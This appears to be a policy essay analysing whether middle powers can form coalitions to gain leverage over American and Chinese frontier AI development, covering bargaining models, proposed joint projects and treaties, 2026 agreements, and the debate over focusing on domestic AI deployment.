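Suppose two states, A and B, make a joint demand. Each can hold to it or accept a separate deal from Washington, such as guaranteed access to the best models. In this table, A's payoff comes first, and the numbers are invented.

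| | B holds | B takes a deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A takes a deal** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If state B holds to the coalition, state A gets 8 by dealing with Washington and 6 by holding. If B deals, A gets 3 by dealing and nothing by holding. A does better by dealing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both deal and get 3 each, half of what they would have got if both had held. Washington offers 8 only while there is a coalition to break up, so a state might even join one in order to be bought out.

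A deposit can change this. If each state puts in 4 and forfeits it by leaving, dealing brings only 4 or −1, depending on what the other state does, and holding is better either way. A deposit of 2.5 would work only if each state expected the other to hold. Washington can still raise its offer, but with a deposit of 4 it would have to pay more than 10.

Repetition helps too. If the states face the same choice every year and never trust a defector again, a defector gets 8 once and 3 a year afterwards, instead of 6 every year. Cooperating is then worthwhile if each state values next year's result at least 40% as much as this year's. That condition is not demanding for a trade pact, but a government that expects AI to settle the balance of power within two years has little reason to care about its reputation after that.

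The US has also considered restricting which other initiatives Pax Silica members can join. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI opportunity. According to the draft, countries can't combine membership in Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was China's new AI cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of allies. It isn't known whether the US sent the letter.

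Britain may be the most likely to defect from a coalition. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, doubts that it would refuse an offer of huge data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. British Progress, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, urges the British government to make its access to AI serve the interests of both Washington and the frontier developers, and to prepare to lose that access. This advice is reasonable for Britain, but other middle powers could not rely on a partner that followed it.

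### Buying together

Brookings proposes the least confrontational design, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Members would pool whatever requires scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, and keep national control over how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and ports, where American companies are less dominant than in chatbots and where many buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. A practical starting point would be Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, which has attracted 44 investors.

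The plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings concedes that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Brookings wants public purchasing to fill part of the gap. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% would create €20 billion of annual demand, twice the public money offered for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Members would reserve a share of their spending in certain categories and let each other's companies compete for it. World Trade Organization rules limit such favouritism, though they contain security exceptions.

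The proposal contains no safety terms for frontier developers, and Brookings warns against using lithography or memory to exert pressure. But such terms would fit naturally into joint purchasing. A common tender could require outside testing of any general-purpose model used in a hospital or power grid, including American models, which the plan would still allow. A developer that refused would lose those contracts while its rivals kept theirs, so the pressure would fall on one company instead of the whole industry.

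To discourage defection, Brookings proposes making access to shared computing, models and tenders depend on continued contributions. This access works like the deposit in the payoff table, except that its value starts near zero. A member that leaves in the first year gives up little because the coalition has built little, and this is also when Washington can break the coalition up most easily. Binding purchase orders at the start would help. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company responsible for delivery and committed launch customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that had a standards association but no comparable product.

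### Building advanced AI together

Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They argue that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", could build competitive frontier models by pooling computers, researchers and specialised data. Members might share pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and then focus on approaches that don't depend on matching American scale.

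By one count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure is less encouraging than it looks, because it includes a French researcher who has spent ten years in California. Bringing that researcher back to France would take a good salary and a lot of compute.

The blueprint could influence American developers through competition. Martinet and colleagues see an unmet demand for reliable AI, especially in valuable industries that need to trust their tools before using them widely. If a multinational developer won customers by meeting that demand, American companies would have a commercial reason to catch up. But this would improve only the kinds of safety that customers pay for, and a model that reads medical scans reliably could still help somebody design a pathogen.

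Member governments would provide much of the computing power. Martinet and colleagues think that existing, planned and achievable capacity is probably enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

Proponents of a joint AI project cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents. Unlike CERN's particle accelerator, an AI model can be copied, so a country that leaves the project could keep a copy and perhaps hand it to Washington as part of a deal. The members could store the model's weights in a few jointly guarded sites, but the departing country's researchers would still remember how they built the model.

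### A frontier model for $500 billion

Leicht estimates that it would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model by copying the methods of American developers.

| Item | Cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million leading Nvidia chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the data centres open | 25 |
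| The best teams and technology from companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Payments to households, industries and host regions to keep political support | 80 |

(Leicht calls the last item "a package of bribes", though some governments were considering similar spending anyway.)

The annual cost of $125 billion is about 18% of the $700 billion or more that Brookings expects five American companies to spend on capital projects in 2026. Leicht argues that the project could manage with less than these companies because it wouldn't have to serve huge numbers of customers at first. But spending at the frontier is rising. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, that company alone would spend over $400 billion in the next two years. Leicht admits to being no expert on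 chips and data centres and claims only that the estimate is the right order of magnitude.

National treasuries would pay most of the initial cost and own the resulting company. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Each government would irrevocably commit most of its contribution of money and infrastructure in advance, and would lose its shares if it left early. This upfront commitment is much larger than the one in the Brookings plan.

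The project would also need American chips. If Washington blocked them, the coalition would restrict supplies such as lithography machines, partly so that Nvidia would lobby on its behalf. Leicht calls this the "coercion shield". The coalition would be asking Washington only to keep allowing a profitable export, so the threat is more believable than most chokepoint threats. But the shield is weakest in the coalition Leicht thinks most likely, which lacks most of the memory and the photoresist because it excludes South Korea and Japan.

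Leicht wants the project to respond to its governments' concerns about safety. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" with a team of experts to deal with it. The czars would have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, and the shield would use up the leverage that might have won concessions from them. Leicht doesn't expect governments to attempt any of this, and suggests some readers will treat the essay as proof that AI sovereignty is unattainable.

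In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes a cheaper version, in which the coalition would pool the same chokepoints and use them to negotiate for access to American models. Its members would not lose $500 billion if the coalition fell apart, but because they would have made no deposit, Washington could buy them out more easily.

Forethought proposes a more unusual use of leverage. It wants middle powers to keep as much leverage as they can while AI advances, then use it to make sure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This demand concerns how developers design their models, so meeting it would be a real change in safety practices. Compliance would be extremely hard to check, because testers would have to rule out a secret loyalty in a system that might be cleverer than they are.

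### A treaty with penalties

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI have published the only one of the four designs whose main purpose is to stop dangerous development. They propose that middle powers sign a treaty against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. They reject what they call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country sides with a superpower and hopes the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning the AI race.

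The treaty would work in three stages:

1. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.
2. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them.
3. If a country crossed a specified red line, all the members would impose the same penalty together. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

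The treaty would place far stricter demands on developers than any of the other designs. Conjecture and ControlAI intend it to bring countries into a verification scheme like that of Scher and colleagues. That scheme would limit training runs to a hundredth of the amount of computing that California uses to define a frontier model.

The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have roughly 30% of world GDP at market exchange rates but only about 9% of the world's population. To meet the population condition, they would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Many of these countries worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about its risks.

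The threshold solves part of the defection problem. In the payoff table, a state that holds alone gets nothing. Under the treaty, a government can sign early and lose little, because the restrictions don't apply until enough others have joined. After that, each member loses trade. If the United States stayed out, British hospitals might lose American AI models by their own government's choice, much as they lost Fable 5 in June 2026. Every member would be tempted to keep buying American models. Acting together spreads retaliation across the members, but somebody would still have to punish a member that cheated.

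MIRI, the research group behind the verification scheme, argues that a ban doesn't need every country to join if a coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible if the coalition includes the United States. Middle powers control essential chipmaking machines and memory, but American companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud.

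The threats would be more believable if members thought that superintelligence might kill everyone, since they would then gain enormously by stopping it. But the superpowers would have to be convinced that members believed this, and a country that thought it was about to win the race might accept years of isolation. The treaty's designers concede this and say that economic pressure has to come early. The threat of force is the least believable, because the two main targets have nuclear weapons.

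### Would another frontier project worsen the race?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman conclude from them that a race raises the risk of great-power war, loss of control of AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They were writing about the United States, but an allied project would add another competitor, another set of weights to steal, and another reason for the leaders not to slow down.

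Supporters could reply that a coalition with its own frontier developer would have something to offer in negotiations. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly, perhaps over a decade. A coalition that was building advanced models could agree to slow down too, which would give it more to trade than a coalition that wasn't.

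The problem with this reply is that Leicht's coercion shield depends on the Americans dismissing the project as a likely failure. While they do, the project probably won't make them race harder, but they also have no reason to slow down in return for its restraint. If they begin to take it seriously, it gains bargaining value but also becomes more likely to make them race harder.

The deposit makes this worse. A government that forfeits its shares by leaving has a strong reason to stay in the project and to oppose stopping it. The coalition would have to decide, before spending the money, what would make it pause. It would also have to let members vote for a pause without losing their stakes. Otherwise, it might behave much like the companies it was meant to restrain.

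### What governments have signed

Carney has done the most to promote a coalition, though much of it in speeches. At Davos in January 2026 he warned that middle powers not "at the table" would be "on the menu", according to bne IntelliNews' *Carney leads middle power coalition drive as CANZUK gains traction* (2026). In February he offered to help connect the EU with the CPTPP, a Pacific trade bloc, which would be very complex, according to Semafor's *Canada pushes for more middle-power trade integration* (2026). On 13 June, the day after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5, he told an audience in Dublin that middle powers could "compete for favor" or combine.

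The agreements and joint statements have been more modest.

| Date in 2026 | Parties | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Canada and France | To make it easier to exchange classified information |
| 21 September | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | To call for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body |
| 13 October | Britain and Canada | To work on compatible AI security standards and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership |
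| 30 October | Canada and the EU | A digital trade agreement and closer work on regulation |
| 9 November | Six governments and ten companies, in Paris | To publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and build a shared public repository |

(The sources, in order, are unpublished.ca (2026); Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*; Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026); Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*; and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).)

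The September call and the Paris declaration deal most directly with frontier developers. Any of the 21 governments could require testing in its own market without waiting for a global body, so new national laws would be a good sign that they were serious. In Paris, the signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That commitment could become important, but few authorities have set such standards. Of the six governments, only the Netherlands controls a major chokepoint in the chip supply chain. Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea were not among the first signatories.

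Canada and Germany have gone furthest in pooling money for safety, through their joint support for LawZero. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) says the two countries are also backing the growth of Cohere after its merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha. Their joint backing for Cohere is a small version of the multinational developer in the blueprint. Joint purchasing has a precedent in SAFE, an EU defence programme. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* notes that Canada was the first non-EU country to join, and that membership lets Canadian companies bid for the programme's contracts.

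Britain's position is less clear. It coordinates the network of safety institutes and has its G20 plan, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance cooperation among middle powers. But when Washington cut off access in June, the British government reportedly asked it to exempt British users, not all the allies.

None of these governments is known to have promised to withhold anything, or to share the burden if Washington punishes one of them. Their first real test may come if the American bill on ASML's sales to China becomes law, since the Dutch government plans to respond together with the EU. If other European countries accepted American tariffs to protect a Dutch company, a joint threat over AI safety would be much more credible.

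## The argument for giving up influence over AI development

Coalitions are so hard to hold together that some people think middle powers should stop trying to change what American and Chinese developers do. Leicht made this case in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* in early 2026, a few months before estimating the cost of the allied frontier model. Leicht was writing for safety advocates, the funders, researchers and campaigners who worry mainly about catastrophes from very advanced AI. Leicht argued that they should give up on influencing the development of frontier models and help their own countries with deployment, which is what happens once people start using the models.

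Market rules count here as attempts to influence development because Leicht expects developers to apply any demanding European rule to the models they sell worldwide (the Brussels effect).

### Has pressure from abroad worked?

Leicht's first premise is that foreign laws and treaties have barely affected frontier developers. Leicht thinks well of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, but doubts that the EU could enforce it once it became a real burden on developers, because they could ask the US government to step in. Leicht also doubts that the chapter brings much more transparency than California's law does. Leicht suspects that most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI have never heard of the "red lines" that campaigners promoted at the UN. Leicht credits ControlAI with at least being honest in its plan about what success would take, but thinks no government would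 accept the plan.

The Astralis Foundation takes a different view in its $10 million call for proposals, which says middle powers have already made AI safer. It credits the EU with the first binding rules for frontier companies, Britain with inventing the safety institute, and Singapore with the shared research agenda. Astralis doesn't say what any developer did differently as a result, so these examples are weak evidence against Leicht.

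AISI's record is better evidence, since OpenAI fixed safeguards that the institute's testers had broken. But Leicht was criticising regulation, lobbying, threats and treaties, and AISI relies on none of them. So the premise looks roughly right about pressure, which has not clearly produced a level 4 change in frontier safety, but it would be wrong if applied to help that developers want.

### What political attention does

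Leicht also expects pressure to work less well as politicians pay more attention to AI. Europe's privacy law succeeded partly because mid-level officials negotiated it quietly, and companies had built their compliance systems before anyone powerful objected. Opponents now object sooner. Governments also treat AI as a matter of national strategy, so they are less willing to leave it to technical officials.

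OpenAI's response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting is a partial counterexample. Canadian ministers got results within days while the country was paying attention. However, they were asking OpenAI to report more of its dangerous users to the police, which did not require it to train or test its models differently, and Washington had little reason to object. Public attention may strengthen a government's position with a company but weaken its position with the company's own government, in which case it helps most with demands that Washington doesn't oppose.

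### Does it provoke a backlash?

The third premise is that foreign pressure harms the safety cause in the United States. American safety advocates already have to deny that they want to import "European-style" rules. A plan to constrain American companies through foreign law also looks like a way to bypass American voters, and Leicht warns that one or two media campaigns could convince the public that it is one.

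Leicht concedes that this perception hasn't spread yet, and the November 2026 elections suggest that it still hadn't. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from those that wanted more safety or tighter limits on the industry. Two of these groups campaigned against eleven candidates, all of whom lost. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

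Some of the eleven probably lost for other reasons, since the Democrats won almost everywhere. And these were Americans campaigning for American rules, so the results don't show that voters would accept rules from Brussels. But if foreign campaigns had badly damaged the safety cause, its supporters would probably have done worse.

### The cost at home

Leicht's last premise is that work on foreign developers uses up talent, money and credibility that safety advocates need at home. For example, many advocates have been reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race. A minister who hears this may decide that advocates put the world's interests before the country's, and stop listening when they warn about criminals using AI.

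In a comment on the essay, oladimeji replies that the two kinds of work support each other. A Nigerian official who understands how AI systems fail can protect Nigerians better and also has more to contribute to international talks. AISI is a good example, because British officials also learn from its tests what to defend against. The trade-off is harder with threats, because a government has to choose whether to use a threat to demand access or safety.

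Leicht and Yoshua Bengio are two of the six advisers to the Astralis scheme. The essay had urged funders to issue calls for proposals on middle powers, and the scheme is one such call. But two of the scheme's five headings, "Using leverage to make AI safer" and "Helping the great powers coordinate", cover the kind of work that Leicht wanted most advocates to stop doing. An adviser needn't agree with everything a scheme funds, and Leicht had written that it would be healthy for some organisations to keep pursuing global goals.

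Applications closed on 23 October, with decisions due within eight weeks. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, so the money could pay for five to a hundred projects. How Astralis divides the money among the headings will be better evidence of the field's priorities than the list of advisers.

### What middle powers would do instead

Leicht gives four reasons why work on deployment would make the world safer:

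1. **Misuse.** Criminals may attack middle powers early, because their people are rich and their governments are slow to prepare. A government that can't control the models would have to pay for defences, and other countries could use those too.
2. **Poverty.** If American AI replaces workers, the US government can tax the companies and redistribute the money. A middle power may lose both the wages and the tax revenue.
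3. **War.** A country that gets a new military technology first may attack while its advantage lasts, and a rival may attack before it falls further behind. A desperate country might also cut off chip supplies.
4. **Strategy.** Governments that take advanced AI seriously are less likely to make such mistakes.

Leicht developed a fuller programme with Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They pose four questions for these countries: how to guarantee access to imported AI, how to reform public services around it, which economic bottlenecks to occupy, and how to support citizens when income shifts from workers to capital and from their own country to the countries that build AI.

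The first question is the most urgent because American developers have reasons to ration foreign access. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, they worry about misuse, copying by rivals and running short of computing capacity. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends several overlapping import deals, with less advanced domestic models as a backup.

In a June 2026 interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht described one such deal. A country would help a developer build a large data centre, ideally a gigawatt within one to two years, and the developer would promise the country the same models that American customers get. If the US government then tried to restrict access, the developer would have its own reasons to lobby for the country. Leicht prefers this to a deal with the US government, because the government can add unrelated demands, as when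 American negotiators raised food safety standards during talks on a technology deal with Britain.

The June ban on Anthropic's models was an early warning about such promises. Leicht argued in the interview that the loss of Fable 5 didn't breach equal access, because Americans had lost it too. Americans had in practice lost it, but a week later Mythos 5 returned to selected American organisations first. Leicht had already said that to get access to restricted models like Mythos 5, a country would have to meet American security standards as well as have a data centre.

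The economist Caffarra (2026) attacks the programme from the other side, arguing in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* that building European industry around American models would let American companies capture still more of it. Caffarra also complains, in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), that Europeans are being told to pay almost any price for access. By contrast, Forethought argues that heavy use of American AI would protect a country, because cutting it off would cost the companies more. Both effects are real. In the bargaining model, heavier use means a cut-off would hurt both the company and the customer more, and a hospital that can't work without a model probably has more to lose than the company that sells it.

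The programme would improve safety mainly by protecting against misuse. Well-defended networks would also give an escaped AI model fewer places to go. But the programme would not make developers test their models more carefully or make a model less likely to escape.

### Strength first, or demands now?

Leicht leaves "a potential door back" to influence over development, because a middle power that successfully pursued its own interests might become strong enough for the United States and China to take its views seriously. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain already have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

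Forethought also starts from national interest. It wants middle powers to help the United States against China and, in return, to get AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. It advises them not to build frontier models of their own. If Washington refused, they would have to be ready to turn to China, and ultimately to sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to the United States.

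Forethought differs from Leicht mainly on timing. It expects middle powers to lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so it wants them to start making demands now. They could ask to see the rules that govern how AI systems in the US government behave, and insist that powerful military AI obey international law. If the United States seemed to be heading for global dominance, they would demand a pause or a slowdown.

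A recent dispute suggests that the demand about military AI would meet strong resistance. After Anthropic clashed with the Trump administration over how the military could use its models, the administration designated the company a supply chain risk (Newman, 2026, *The table Carney wants a seat at?*). A government that treats one of its own suppliers this way would probably not accept limits on military use from Britain or Japan. Asking to see the rules might be more successful because it is a smaller request.

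Forethought admits that its plan could backfire. If more countries were strong, there might be more wars and more reckless competition, and biological weapons might be harder to control. Alerting middle powers to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

Waiting is also risky. Astralis expects AI that can automate AI research within a decade, and possibly much sooner. If that is right, a country that spends ten years getting stronger may find that the decisions it wanted to influence have already been made elsewhere. Waiting also raises costs. By Leicht's own figures, as given in a summary of the interview by Reed, an allied frontier model costs about $100 billion more with every six months of delay.

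### Washington after the November elections

Leicht's argument assumes that Washington will keep resisting foreign pressure, and that even a Democratic administration wouldn't welcome European regulation of American AI companies. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027 that requires testing and government approval for the most powerful models.

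Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can still veto the bill. Hashim wrote on the morning after the vote that the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign the bill anyway, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition.

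Franzen (2026) argues in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the result gives governments abroad a stronger counterweight to a president whose decisions affect their access to American technology. But Congress would find it hard to stop the next restriction in time. Neither the June ban nor the September request about British testing needed a vote.

The elections weaken Leicht's premise somewhat. If American law required testing, Washington would have less reason to fight a European rule that required the same tests. But the European rule would also have less effect, because developers would already be running the tests. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress could bring closer ties to Europe. A law that let developers count AISI's tests towards an American requirement would be much better evidence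 against Leicht than the election results.

### Do companies write the rules now?

Newman thinks the whole debate gives states too much importance. In this view, private companies already set the rules of the AI era, and middle powers are arriving late. Newman notes that Nvidia's market value is only slightly below Germany's annual GDP. (That compares the price of a company with one year of a country's output, so it is a poor measure of power.)

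Companies write many of the rules that matter for safety, including the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. But they are free to do so only until their own government objects, as Anthropic found twice in 2026.

If Newman were right, middle powers might have more reason to seek influence over development. They could deal directly with the companies, as Canada did with OpenAI, and worry less about the US government.

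### Facts and priorities

Part of this dispute is factual. Leicht and the advocates of leverage disagree about how often outside pressure changes a developer's conduct, whether it provokes a backlash, and how quickly middle powers are losing leverage. Evidence could narrow all three disagreements. For example, if the EU penalised a developer over safety and then backed down under pressure from Washington, Leicht's first premise would look much stronger.

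They also disagree about priorities. Suppose a team can spend three years either on defences at home or on influencing foreign developers. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Project | Chance of helping | Chance of backfiring | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences at home | 50% | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Influence abroad, no backlash | 0.1% | 0 | 10 million | 10,000 |
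| Influence abroad, with backlash | 0.1% | 0.095% | 10 million | 500 |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of success is not enough reason to give up on influencing AI development, because the disaster it might prevent would be so large. But if trying to influence development also had a slightly smaller chance of causing the same disaster, defences would be the better choice, even though the attempt would still be more likely to help than to harm. For people who worry mostly about catastrophes, Leicht's claim about backlash therefore matters more than the claim that pressure rarely works, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

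A Dutch minister might choose defences even if there were no backlash. About 0.2% of the world's people live in the Netherlands, so if a disaster killed people evenly across the world, influence abroad would save only about 20 Dutch lives on average, compared with 1,000 from defences at home. Some safety advocates answer that preventing such a disaster should be every government's top national priority. Leicht replies that nobody has had much success promoting that idea.
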